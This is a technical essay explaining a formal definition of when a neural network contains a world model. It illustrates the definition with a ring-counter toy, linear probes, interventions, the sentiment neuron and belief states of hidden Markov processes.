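# Computation that factors through a representation of the data-generating process

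## What it means for a computation to pass through a state

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers a little at a time until the function's outputs fit a body of data. The data come from some process, such as a game or people writing to one another. This data-generating process (the world, for short) has states that the data reveal only in part. A network might produce good outputs by using an internal state that represents the state of the world, or it might produce them in some quite different way. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) use this difference to define when a network's computation factors through a representation of the process behind its data.

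Two programs for tic-tac-toe each receive the moves of a game in order and output the resulting board. The first looks up the moves in a table with one row for every possible sequence, which makes 549,946 rows if games stop at a win and the empty game is counted, and prints the board stored there. The second starts from an empty grid, writes an X or an O in the right square at each move, and prints the grid at the end. Both programs are right on every input, so comparing their outputs can't distinguish them. But Li and colleagues, who use such a table as an example, think it is unhelpful to say that the table has a model of the game.

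The two programs differ in what they do between input and output. Suppose that in one game X takes the centre, O a corner and X an edge square, and that in another X takes the same two squares in the opposite order. In the second program, both games produce the same grid in memory, and from then on the program runs identically for both. Only 5,478 different grids can arise. The first program's table has a separate row for each game. These two rows contain the same board, but a typing error in one would not affect the other. Extending the game to a four-by-four board would mean enlarging the grid in the second program and replacing the table in the first.

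The modern definition of a function does not distinguish the two tic-tac-toe programs. Students now learn that a function is a set of input-output pairs, so two algorithms that give the same output for every input are the same function. Taylor recalls in *Practical Foundations of Mathematics* that for Euler a function was an expression, a recipe for calculating. In something like Euler's sense, the two programs are different functions.

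Researchers have argued for years over which of the two programs a large neural network resembles. Some think these networks imitate surface statistics. Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, describes a skin lesion classifier that was more likely to output "malignant" when the photograph contained a ruler, because rulers and malignant lesions went together in its training data. She cites Subbarao Kambhampati and Yann LeCun among those who attribute the success of language models to approximate retrieval from memorized text, and The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* argues that such models more likely learn "bags of heuristics" than a model of the world. Others think the networks model the processes behind the data. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that text is a projection of the world, so a network that learns to predict text accurately learns a compressed representation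 of what the text is about. The 2026 paper *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* reports that the geometry of networks' internal representations often mirrors the structure of the world behind their training data. Gary Marcus, in *muddles about models*, replies to findings of this type that a correlation with space or time is not yet a representation of either. In a 2022 survey that Mitchell describes, language researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense.

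Part of this disagreement is about the word "model". Jacob Andreas, in a blog post that Mitchell summarizes, orders the things people call models by the questions they can be used to answer. A lookup table covers only a fixed list of questions. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun, and an orrery, which has moving parts, also shows where the planets will be relative to one another at a later time. Only a simulator can help answer how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier. Li and colleagues work at the level of the map, asking whether a network represents the current state of the world and setting aside whether it can simulate how an action would change that state.

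### Layers, activations and cuts

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, called activations, and produces a new list for the next layer. We write X for the set of possible inputs, Y for the set of possible outputs and Z for the set of possible activations at some chosen layer. Everything the network does up to that layer is a function f1 from X to Z, and everything it does afterwards is a function f2 from Z to Y. The whole network is the composition f = f2∘f1, which means f(x) = f2(f1(x)), with the function on the right acting first.

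The split is sound only if every route from input to output passes through Z. In a plain network, any complete layer meets this condition. Many networks also have residual connections, which carry numbers around a layer and add them to its output. In those networks, Li and colleagues take Z after the addition. Transformers, the design behind most current language models, compute separate activations for each token (a word or piece of a word), so Z must include the activations for all the tokens at one layer. Otherwise, information could reach the output through the tokens left out.

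### Factoring

A function f *factors through* a function g if the value of g is enough to compute f, meaning that f = h∘g for some function h. Equivalently, inputs with the same value of g always have the same value of f. This condition is often easier to check. LeanSearch, a search tool for computer-checked mathematics, lists it as the definition and the existence of h as a theorem.

Suppose first that f = h∘g. If g(a) = g(b), then f(a) = h(g(a)) = h(g(b)) = f(b), so the same-value condition holds. Conversely, suppose that the condition holds. For each value s that g takes, let h(s) = f(a), where a is any input with g(a) = s. The choice of a doesn't matter because f has the same value on all such inputs. For values that g never takes, h can have any value. Mizar, another system for computer-checked proofs, contains this construction with the same two cases. The construction defines h as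 a lookup table and doesn't guarantee that h is simple, which will matter once the functions belong to a network.

### A counter on a ring

For example, a counter starts on cell 0 of a ring of four cells, numbered 0 to 3. At each moment it either stays or steps to the next cell, and from cell 3 it steps back to cell 0. The network receives a string of bits, 0 for "stay" and 1 for "step", and must answer whether the counter ends on cell 0. After 1100 the counter has taken two steps and is on cell 2, so the right answer is no. After 1111 it has gone all the way round to cell 0, so the right answer is yes.

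The cell is the hidden state of this process because it does not appear in the input. Each bit is only a partial observation, because a 1 shows that the counter moved but not where it moved from. Here the bits together determine the cell, since the start is known and the counter has no other way to move. In other processes, even a long record of observations may leave several states possible.

Let p map a bit string to the counter's cell, which is the remainder when the number of 1s in the string is divided by four. The cells and answers for four-bit strings are as follows.

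| Cell | Strings that end there | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0000, 1111 | yes |
| 1 | 1000, 0100, 0010, 0001 | no |
| 2 | 1100, 1010, 1001, 0110, 0101, 0011 | no |
| 3 | 1110, 1101, 1011, 0111 | no |

Every row has a single answer, so the same-value condition holds. The right answer therefore factors through the cell, and h is the rule "yes for cell 0, no for the others". This is true for strings of any length.

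The right answer does not factor through the last bit, because 1111 and 0111 both end in 1 but have different answers. It also does not factor through whether the number of 1s is odd or even, because 1100 and 1111 both have an even number of 1s but different answers. The answer factors through the cell, but the reverse is not true, because 1000 and 1100 both get a no although the counter is on cell 1 for the first and cell 2 for the second.

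A commutative diagram represents such a claim. Each corner is a set, and each arrow is a function from one set to another.

```
  bit strings ------ f ------> answers
         \                     ^
          p                   h
           \                 /
            v               /
             cells 0,1,2,3
```

Two routes lead from the bit strings to the answers. The diagram *commutes* if both routes give the same result from every starting point, that is, if f = h∘p. For 1100, both routes give no, and the lower one goes through cell 2. For 1111, both give yes, and the lower one goes through cell 0. If the lower route went through "odd" or "even" instead of the cell, no h would make the diagram commute, because h would have to send "even" to yes for 1111 and to no for 1100. A larger diagram commutes if every two routes with the same start and end give the same result.

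### From the task to the network

The right answer factors through the cell because of how the task is defined. The same is therefore true of the output of any network that always answers correctly, however it computes the answer, even if it is a lookup table with sixteen rows. The network's output also factors through its own activations at Z, but any full cut has this property by construction. Neither fact establishes a connection between Z and the cell.

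Requiring the cell to factor through Z, so that the activations always determine the counter's position, would still connect them too weakly. If f1 never sends two inputs to the same activations, the same-value condition holds trivially, and every function of the input factors through f1. LeanSearch lists this as a theorem about injective functions, which keep different inputs apart. A network could copy its input unchanged into Z and pass the test for the cell and for any other function of the string. The formal definition of a world model therefore also limits the complexity of the function from Z to the state.

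Researchers usually consider only linear functions. A linear function multiplies each number in a list by a fixed weight and adds up the results, often along with a constant. The number of 1s in a string is a linear function of its bits, with every weight equal to 1, but the cell is not a linear function of the bits because the count wraps around at four. A *probe* is a simple function, usually linear, that researchers fit to a network's activations to predict some feature of the world.

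A linear probe can read a counter's current cell from either of two toy networks for four-bit strings. In the tracking network, Z has four activations, one for each cell; the one for the current cell is 1 and the rest are 0. The output is yes when the activation for cell 0 is 1. In the lookup network, Z has sixteen activations, one for each string, and the output is yes when the activation for 0000 or the one for 1111 is on. The probe uses the weights 0, 1, 2 and 3 for the tracking network. For the lookup network it uses sixteen weights, which form a second table that lists the cell for each string.

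We can distinguish the lookup network from the tracking network by fitting a probe to each without the string 0011, then testing both probes on that string. In the tracking network, 0011 produces the same activations as 1100, and the probe correctly returns cell 2. In the lookup network, 0011 switches on an activation that was off for every other string. The data used to fit the probe therefore don't determine that activation's weight, and the probe can be right only by luck. So a probe's success means little until we know how much of the computation the probe itself does.

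A second gap appears if we add four activations for the cells to the lookup network and don't connect them to anything later in the network. A probe will then read the cell perfectly from activations that have no effect on the output. Li and colleagues raise this possibility in general form, with a two-part Z where the first part contains the world model and f2 uses only the second.

An *intervention* tests for this. The experimenter stops the computation at Z, overwrites some of the activations and lets f2 run on the altered values. Suppose the experimenter runs the tracking network on the string 1100, then switches off the activation for cell 2 and switches on the one for cell 0. The output changes from no to yes, as it should if the counter were on cell 0. The same edit to the idle activations in the enlarged lookup network doesn't change the output, which shows that the network doesn't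 use them. But interventions can also mislead. Switching off the lookup network's activation for 1100 and switching on the one for 1111 also changes its output from no to yes, although no part of that network stands for a cell. A convincing test has to vary which activations it replaces and where the new values come from, as interchange interventions do by copying them from a run on another input.

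## The definition of a world model inside a network

The ring counter, the tracking network and the probe all fit into the diagram that Li and colleagues use to define a world model. W is the world, which here is the set of runs the counter can make. The observation function α turns a run into an input in X by writing 0 for each "stay" and 1 for each "step". As before, f1 maps X to Z and f2 maps Z to Y. The new corner is M, a simplified state of the world, which here is the cell where the run ends.

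```
         f1          f2
    X --------> Z --------> Y
    ^           |
  α |           | g
    |           v
    W --------> M
         φ1
```

Two functions lead to M. The modelling function φ1 goes there directly from the world, and the readout g goes there from the activations. Z contains the world model M if both routes from W to M always agree:

φ1 = g∘f1∘α

Suppose the counter steps twice and then stays twice. It ends on cell 2, so φ1 gives 2. On the other route, α outputs 1100, f1 switches on the tracking network's activation for cell 2, and g, with its weights 0, 1, 2 and 3, also gives 2. The two routes agree in the same way for all sixteen runs, so the equation holds.

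Most worlds are much harder to write down. Li and colleagues illustrate the diagram with a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a real living room, the input is a camera image, and M is the robot's position on a floor plan. Nobody can state W or α exactly for a living room, but the definition only requires knowing enough about W to specify φ1. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, it helps to know that each person was trying to draw one of ten digits, even though no formula can describe the people, pens and scanners.

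### Why both functions must be simple

Without further restrictions, every network satisfies the equation. If g returns the value of any chosen activation, φ1 is defined as g∘f1∘α, and M is the set of resulting values, then the two sides of the equation are the same function by definition. The activation "models" whatever mixture of circumstances determines its value, and no experiment could show otherwise.

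Fixing φ1 in advance doesn't solve the problem if g is still unrestricted, because g can then do the counting itself, even in a network that only copies its input. Li and colleagues note that we would then have learned that the data determine M, but very little about the network.

The definition therefore requires φ1 and g to come from classes of simple functions, F_W and F_Z, which the researcher specifies beforehand. F_Z is usually the class of linear functions. A stricter choice allows only single coordinates, so that g must be the value of one neuron, and a looser one allows neural networks with a limited number of units. Specifying the classes beforehand matters because a researcher who keeps enlarging a class until some readout works will end up with a readout that computes the answer itself.

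If the world is itself mathematical, as the counter is, F_W can be a standard class of simple mathematical functions. Otherwise, Li and colleagues suggest using the functions that a person can describe and understand.

### Learned and emergent world models

Even with simple functions, M may be in Z only because it was already in the input. Li and colleagues call a world model *learned* if no function h in a class F_X of simple functions from X to M satisfies

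h = g∘f1

F_X should match F_Z, so if the readout is linear, h ranges over linear functions of the input. "Learned" has nothing to do with training here, so a tracking network that someone wired by hand can contain a learned world model.

For the counter, whether this condition holds depends on the length of the string. With three bits, the number of 1s never reaches four, so the cell is x1 + x2 + x3. This is a linear function of the input, so the world model is not learned, however accurately the network tracks the cell. With four bits, no linear h gives the cell, so the world model is learned. The string 0000 ends on cell 0, so the constant in h would have to be 0. Each string with a single 1 ends on cell 1, so every weight would have to be 1. But then h would give 4 for 1111, which ends on cell 0.

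Whether the world model counts as learned also depends on how M is written. Suppose we place the cells around a circle instead of numbering them from 0 to 3, with cell 0 at (1, 0), cell 1 at (0, 1), cell 2 at (−1, 0) and cell 3 at (0, −1). With three bits, the first coordinate is 1 for 000 and 0 for each string with a single 1, so a linear h would need the constant 1 and three weights of −1. For 111 this gives −2, but the right value is 0. No linear h works, so the world model is now learned with only three bits. The tracking network is the same in both cases, and a linear readout can obtain either version of M from its four activations. Moving the cells from a line to a circle can change the verdict, but shifting or rescaling M never does, because a linear function of a linear readout is still linear.

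M may also be in Z only because the task asks for it. If a network's job is to report the cell, nobody should be surprised to find the cell one layer before the output. Li and colleagues call a world model *emergent* if no h in a class F_Y of simple functions from Y to M satisfies

h∘f2 = g

The counter's world model is emergent because no function of its yes-or-no output can distinguish cells 1, 2 and 3. A trained network might be less clear-cut, since it usually outputs graded confidences. If its confidence in "no" differed slightly for each cell, a function of the output could recover the cell. Li and colleagues explicitly set aside another common use of "emergent" among researchers, for abilities that appear suddenly during training.

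### Conditions on the rest of the network

The conditions so far leave open whether f2 uses M at all. The enlarged lookup network, with its four idle activations for the cells, meets every one of them. The strongest remedy is to require a function φ2 from M to Y such that

φ2∘g = f2

Li and colleagues call such a world model *causally complete*. For the counter, φ2 is the rule "yes for cell 0, no for the others". Combining this equation with the first one gives

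f∘α = f2∘f1∘α = φ2∘g∘f1∘α = φ2∘φ1

The map from the world to the network's output now passes through M, so we can predict whatever the network does with a state of the world from the simplified state alone. This is what it means for the computation to factor through a representation of the data-generating process. Li and colleagues think a complete world model is possible for synthetic tasks, such as modular addition, but don't expect anyone to find one inside ChatGPT.

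Suppose that the tracking network gets a second output, which repeats the first bit of the string. The strings 1000 and 0100 both end on cell 1 but now have different outputs, so the cell no longer determines Y. It still determines the yes-or-no answer. To cover such cases, Li and colleagues add a set A, which contains a simplified aspect of the output, and a function h from Y to A. (This h is one that the researcher supplies, unlike the functions of the same name whose absence the earlier conditions require.)

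```
         f1          f2
    X --------> Z --------> Y
    ^           |           |
  α |           | g         | h
    |           v           v
    W --------> M --------> A
         φ1          φ2
```

M is a *causal* world model if

h∘f2 = φ2∘g, and h∘f2∘f1 is not constant

In the example, h discards the repeated bit. The second requirement rules out trivial solutions, because an h that sent every output to 0 would satisfy the equation in any network and for any M. Both causal equations must hold for every activation in Z, including those that no input produces, so researchers must alter activations to check them.

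A *local* world model satisfies these conditions only on a subset W′ of the world's states. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas as an example. The study gave a language model English descriptions of actions in a small domain and found that its activations tracked the resulting situation. There was no evidence that the same readout was meaningful when the model processed text on other subjects. Li and colleagues speculate that local world models are the most we can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

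### The sentiment neuron

The definition's main worked example comes from Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. Such a network reads text one character at a time and carries a list of activations forward. The training used no labels showing which reviews were favourable, yet the value of one of the network's 4,096 units separated positive from negative reviews. On a standard set of film reviews, a threshold on this single unit labelled 92.30 percent correctly, compared with 92.88 percent for a classifier that used all 4,096.

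The formal pieces line up with the counter as follows.

| Symbol | Ring counter | Sentiment neuron |
|---|---|---|
| W | runs of the counter | people writing reviews, including their emotions |
| α | recording moves as bits | writing and collecting the reviews |
| X | bit strings | review text |
| f1 | from bits to the four activations | the network's calculations up to Z |
| Z | four activations | 4,096 activations |
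| f2 | from the activations to the answer | the network's final calculations |
| Y | yes or no | the next character |
| M | the final cell | the writer's sentiment |
| φ1 | where the run ends | a person's judgement of the sentiment |
| g | weights 0, 1, 2 and 3 | the value of one neuron |
| A | the answer itself | the sentiment of the generated text |
| h | leaves the answer unchanged | a person's judgement of that text |
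| φ2 | yes for cell 0 only | high values to positive text, low values to negative text |

For the causal part, Radford and colleagues intervened on the unit, holding it at 1 or −1 while the network generated reviews. (Li and colleagues give the two values as 1 and 0.) At 1 the network wrote praise, such as a recommendation for a hammock, and at −1 it wrote complaints about broken or useless goods. Y has to stand for the whole generated text here, because nobody can judge the sentiment of a single character. The match between the unit's value and the text's sentiment is imperfect, since some of the negative reviews contained positive sentences. The world model is also far from complete, because knowing that a reviewer is pleased hardly determines the next letter.

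The neuron is a plausible case of an emergent world model, because the task is to predict characters, not to judge reviews. It is harder to say whether it is learned. If g must be a single coordinate of Z, then h should be a single coordinate of X, and no single character reveals the sentiment of a review. But linear functions of word and phrase counts come close to the network's accuracy. On the film reviews, a classifier of this type that Radford and colleagues cite reached 91.87 percent, slightly less than the single neuron. On a large set of Yelp reviews, a linear classifier on the 500,000 most frequent phrases reached 95.64 percent, slightly more than a classifier on all the network's activations. These classifiers have many more weights than a threshold on one neuron, so the comparison isn't equal. Still, word and phrase counts reveal much of a review's sentiment without a network that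 reads the text in order.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, questioned how important the sentiment neuron is. On sentences from film reviews, a classifier trained on all the network's activations was 91.76 percent accurate, compared with 91.87 percent for one trained without the neuron and 88.52 percent for one trained on the neuron alone. They also trained 1,000 classifiers, each on a random group of 100 neurons, and most did better than the sentiment neuron alone.

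So sentiment is spread across many neurons. This doesn't refute the world model, because the definition requires only that at least one simple g exists. It also doesn't bear directly on the intervention, since Donnelly and Roegiest tested classifiers they had attached to the network, not the text it generates. But it makes the causal equation less secure. If f2 also takes sentiment from other neurons, the value of one neuron can't determine the sentiment of the output by itself. Li and colleagues mention the objection in a footnote, where they call the results unclear and say their argument doesn't depend on them.

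Another of their tests seems to me a bigger problem for the first equation. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence, the accuracy of the classifier on all the final activations fell to 52.17 percent. A human reader would hardly reverse their opinion of a scathing review because of one added word. φ1 and this readout disagree on such texts, which fits Radford and colleagues' remark that the unit estimates *local* sentiment as the network processes the text. A readout of this kind may represent the mood of the last few words better than the state of the writer.

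### Structure that the data already contain

Phrase counts are only one way training data can carry a model of the world. Li and colleagues warn in particular about word co-occurrence, which is how often two words appear near each other. Methods such as word2vec and GloVe turn these counts into a list of numbers for each word, called an embedding, and directions among the embeddings correspond to distinctions such as gender or the relation of a country to its capital. Even the baselines in the GloVe paper, which are just linear projections of the counts, come remarkably close to GloVe's performance.

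Later work explains one such structure mathematically. Language models tend to arrange the months of the year in a circle, and Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle from co-occurrence alone. Suppose that the association between two months, measured as how far they exceed chance in appearing together, depends only on the gap d between them around the year. Call it c(d). The associations then form a table with twelve rows and columns, whose entry for months i and j is c(i − j). Embedding methods in effect compute the table's eigenvectors, which are lists of numbers that the table, used as a matrix, only rescales. For a table of this form, a cosine wave is an eigenvector:

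Σ_j c(i − j) cos(2πj/12) = λ cos(2πi/12), where λ = Σ_d c(d) cos(2πd/12)

Replacing j by i − d and expanding the cosine shows this. The sine terms cancel because the association is the same d months forwards as d months backwards. The sine wave of the same length is also an eigenvector, with the same λ. When the association fades with distance, the slowest waves, which complete one cycle in twelve months, have the largest λ once the average has been subtracted, so they supply the two leading coordinates. Month i then lies at a point proportional to (cos(2πi/12), sin(2πi/12)), and the twelve months form a circle in calendar order.

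This is the same shape as the counter's circle of cells. Karkada and colleagues found close agreement with their formulas in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in large language models. The circle remained when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months together, because many other words vary with the season and carry the same information. A circle of months inside a language model is therefore poor evidence that the network has computed anything about the calendar beyond what is in the counts.

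Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, turned the warning into a baseline for probes. For several published results, Barenholtz replaced the language model's activations with fixed word embeddings, averaged over the words of a name or sentence, and fitted the same type of probe. One task was to predict the year in which a historical figure died. The averaged embeddings explained between 42 and 57 percent of the variance, and the activations of Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, explained 78 percent. Most of the language model's advantage lay in choosing the right century. Barenholtz also tested fixed embeddings that give each Wikipedia article its own list of numbers, so they don't confuse people who share a name. For the figures they cover, these embeddings explained 80 percent of the variance and Llama-2-7B explained 82 percent. The language model kept a clearer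 lead on the locations of places. Barenholtz concludes that a successful probe can't distinguish a world model from fixed associations between words, but doesn't conclude that language models lack world models.

Strictly speaking, this test differs from the "learned" condition, because the input to a language model is a sequence of tokens and not a table of co-occurrence counts, which are computed over the training data as a whole. If X has a separate coordinate for each word, a linear h can give every word any value, much as the lookup network does for strings. No property of single words could then count as learned, whatever the counts contained. Fixed embeddings set a more informative standard because they have only 300 numbers per word, and the probe must also work for names it wasn't fitted to.

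The other warning from Li and colleagues concerns systems that change over time. Suppose the state of the world consists of n numbers, and a smooth rule produces each state from the one before. The network receives only one number per moment, such as the angle of a pendulum. One reading doesn't determine the state, since a pendulum at a given angle may be swinging either way. But a theorem that Floris Takens published in the early 1980s implies that, under mild conditions, 2n + 1 successive readings do. These windows of readings form a smooth copy of the space of states. A pendulum's state consists of an angle and a speed, so n is 2 and five readings suffice.

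A network that merely stored its last five inputs would contain a faithful copy of the process's hidden states, so finding such a copy in a network trained to predict the next reading does not show that the network learned it. But the copy in the data may be curved, in which case no linear function of the readings recovers the state. If a linear function of the activations does, the network has straightened the copy, and the world model is learned in the sense of the definition.

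### Random labels and random networks

A probe may also succeed because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They studied probes that use the activations of the language model ELMo to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and used it wherever the word appeared. These labels reflect nothing about English, so the probe has to memorize them word by word. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

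A linear probe was right for 97.2 percent of real labels and 71.2 percent of random ones, and the difference, called its selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network was right for 97.3 percent of the real labels but also 92.8 percent of the random ones. Its selectivity was only 4.5 points, so its accuracy on real labels was much weaker evidence about ELMo. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but selectivity was 5.4 points higher for the second, perhaps because individual words are easier to identify from the first.

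A control task for the counter separates the two toy networks. It labels each of the sixteen strings with a random number. A linear probe on the lookup network fits these labels perfectly, just as it fits the cell, so its selectivity is zero. In the tracking network, strings that end on the same cell have the same activations, so no probe can give them different labels.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to this method because "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but must keep a single label in the control task, so the control hardly resembles language and rewards memorization. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe scored 74.48 percent on random labels and would have counted as the least selective of those compared, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that randomness doesn't guarantee that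 the activations lack the information. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, a total that includes the bits needed for whatever the probe memorizes.

Control tasks randomize the labels, but testing the "learned" condition requires a control that keeps the labels and randomizes the network. Suppose an untrained network has sixteen activations. Each one computes a weighted sum of the four bits plus a constant, with random weights and a random constant, and passes the result through a smooth S-shaped curve. The activations for the sixteen strings form the rows of a sixteen-by-sixteen matrix, which is invertible with probability one. For any sixteen target values, there are then sixteen weights that produce them exactly, so every function of four bits is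 a linear function of these random activations. This includes the cell, which isn't a linear function of the bits, so the untrained network satisfies the formula for a learned world model.

Li and colleagues recommend a check for such cases. Replace f1 with a random function f_random from X to Z and look for a readout g′ in F_Z such that

g′∘f_random = g∘f1

If nobody can find one, f1 is probably doing something substantial. The lookup network fails this check because sixteen random activations serve just as well as its own. The tracking network passes because it has only four activations. Four random activations and a constant span at most five dimensions of the sixteen-dimensional space of functions on four-bit strings, and the cell will almost never lie in that span. Real networks have thousands of activations but usually far more possible inputs, so a random network is a demanding control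 for some properties and an easy one for others.

### Where the definition leaves room for judgement

The weakest part of the definition is probably the standard for φ1. Outside mathematics, a simple function of the world is one that people can understand, and Li and colleagues admit that this family is vague. "Is grammatical" and "is socially toxic" seem clear but are hard to formalize. Their practical answer is to use human labellers, but a labeller who judges a review reads the text, which belongs to X, and has no access to the writer's feelings, which belong to W. The standard also oddly implies that if a network tracks a quantity with no name, its activations begin to contain a world model when someone finds a good description of that quantity, even though the network hasn't changed.

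Comparing the simplicity of functions on different spaces is also difficult. A linear function on 500,000 phrase counts has many more weights than one on 4,096 activations, so the two aren't equally simple even though both are linear. Li and colleagues credit Jacob Andreas with raising this point, and they address it with the random control function, f_random. It has the same output space as f1, so both readouts have the same number of weights.

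Li and colleagues also write every condition as an exact equation, although trained networks rarely satisfy such equations exactly. They explain in an appendix that the equations should hold to a good approximation, and that what counts as good depends on the context. Some researchers accept a readout that is clearly better than chance. Li and colleagues find this reasonable as evidence that a network does more than memorize, but an approximate match could also reflect a mixture of a world model and crude rules of thumb, as later studies of a network trained on Othello games suggest. They would treat such a match as evidence for a world model that explains only part of the network's behaviour.

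Approximation also affects the negative conditions. With four bits, the sum of the bits equals the cell for every string except 1111, so a linear function of the input is right 15 times out of 16. If we accept a readout from Z with 94 percent accuracy, we should also accept this linear function as h, and then the world model no longer counts as learned. With eight bits, the sum is right for only 93 of the 256 strings. In practice, deciding whether a world model is learned requires comparing the accuracy of the best simple function of the activations with that of the best simple function of the input.

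The last question is where to cut a transformer. Researchers often fit probes to the last token only, although a full cut includes every token. Li and colleagues think this still fits the definition, since g can begin by discarding the other tokens. Interventions are harder to fit into the diagram, because a transformer may write a world model into its activations over several layers and also use it in several layers. If an experimenter edits only the last token at one layer, later layers can still retrieve the old information from the other tokens. Editing several layers in turn has worked better, and Li and colleagues interpret this as a collection of interventions at different cuts, each with its own Z. They conclude that a world model can usefully be read from a single layer, but that controlling it may require changes at several.

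### Definitions that also require actions

Many researchers require a world model to do more than represent the current state. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of work on robots that handle objects, calls the definition unsettled and cites several groups for whom a world model must predict the results of actions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes a mechanism that compresses observations and an agent's actions together. Li and colleagues, who set actions aside, point out that other researchers often use "world model" for a whole network trained to predict an environment. Such a network corresponds to f in their diagram and need not contain any M.

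*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) requires three properties of a world model. The internal state must summarize more of the world than the current observation, change over time in a way that helps predict what comes next, and reflect the consequences of an agent's actions. This excludes static representations, so the tracking network would not qualify, because it converts a whole string into a cell at once and has no rule for updating the cell. A recurrent version that updated the cell after each bit would have the first two properties. It would have the third only if the bits were moves an agent could choose.

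*A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) gives a still broader definition, which combines observations, actions, a state consisting of objects and their relations, probabilities for what happens next, and a utility function that scores outcomes for the agent. Two models count as equivalent if they differ only in ways that don't affect the task, for instance if one stores the red block where the other stores the blue block. Li and colleagues have no comparable rule, so their verdict on the counter can change when the cells move from a line to a circle.

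The two papers also use the word "causal" differently. Kori and Russo use it for causes in the world, such as the effect of a push on a block, and they count a prediction about an action as causal only under assumptions such as the absence of hidden common causes. Li and colleagues use it for the effect of M on the network's own output. The sentiment neuron is causal in their sense because changing it changes the text, even if the network does not represent why customers are disappointed.

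## When prediction requires the state of the data-generating process

Li and colleagues define what it means for a network to contain a world model, but their definition does not settle whether a network ever needs one. If accurate prediction required a world model, good outputs would be enough evidence of one, and nobody would have to fit probes. Several theorems come close to proving that accurate prediction does require one. Most of them concern only information, and show that whatever a good predictor keeps from the past must determine some state of the process. Determining whether a simple function can read that state from a network's activations takes further assumptions about how networks learn.

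### Summaries that lose nothing about the future

Suppose a process emits one symbol at a time, and a predictor has seen all the symbols so far. A summary of the past, η(past), is a *sufficient statistic* if it predicts as well as the whole past does:

P(future | η(past)) = P(future | past)

The whole past is trivially sufficient for prediction, so what matters is how much of it a predictor can discard. A predictor of coin tosses with a known bias can discard all of it. If tomorrow's weather depends only on today's, a weather predictor can discard everything before today.

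Computational mechanics, which *What Is a Macrostate?* credits to Crutchfield and Young (1989) among others, identifies the smallest sufficient statistic. It puts two pasts into the same *causal state* if they give the same probability to every future of any length. For processes whose statistics don't change over time, *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) proves that the causal states are sufficient and that no sufficient statistic has lower entropy, which here measures average memory in bits. It also proves that any sufficient statistic with the same entropy is a relabelling of the causal states, except on a set of pasts with total probability zero. The states are "causal" only in the weak sense that, once the current state is known, earlier history doesn't change the forecast.

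The central step in these proofs is short. Suppose a summary has the same value for two pasts that belong to different causal states. A predictor that sees only the summary must blend two different forecasts, and the blend is more uncertain than the separate forecasts are on average. The summary therefore loses information about the future, so it isn't sufficient. It follows that pasts with the same value of a sufficient statistic always have the same causal state. This is the same-value condition for factoring, so for every sufficient statistic η there is a function g with

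causal state = g(η(past))

A network that retains everything relevant to the future therefore has some readout g for the causal state. But the proof doesn't limit the complexity of g, so even a network that only copies its input has such a readout.

### Belief states

The definition of causal states refers only to what an observer can see. When a process has hidden states, another natural summary of the past is the *belief state*, the probability of each hidden state given the observations so far. *Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) notes that the belief state is a sufficient statistic.

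To update a belief, let T^(x) be a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, when in state i, emits the symbol x and moves to state j. Write the current belief as a row of probabilities η. After the symbol x, the new belief is

η′ = η T^(x) / (η T^(x) **1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the probability of seeing x. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, write the belief after a whole sequence in the same way, with one matrix for each symbol.

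For example, suppose a process has two hidden states, A and B. It emits a 1 with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.2 in state B, and otherwise a 0. After each symbol it stays in its state with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. The predictor starts with an even prior and sees a 1. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the process was in state A when it emitted the symbol:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

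The process may have switched since then, so the probability that it is in state A now is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The chance that the next symbol is another 1 is 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644. The matrix formula does the Bayesian step and the transition at once:

T^(1) = [0.72 0.08; 0.02 0.18], so (0.5, 0.5) T^(1) = (0.37, 0.13)

Dividing by the sum, 0.5, gives (0.74, 0.26). Longer sequences work the same way.

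| Symbols so far | Probability of state A now | Probability that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.740 | 0.644 |
| 1, 1 | 0.835 | 0.701 |
| 1, 0 | 0.433 | 0.460 |
| 0, 1 | 0.567 | 0.540 |

The last two rows have different beliefs even though each sequence contains a single 1, so counting the 1s is not enough to determine the belief. There are also far more beliefs than hidden states. Each further 1 in an unbroken run raises the probability of state A towards about 0.872 without reaching it, so these runs alone produce infinitely many beliefs.

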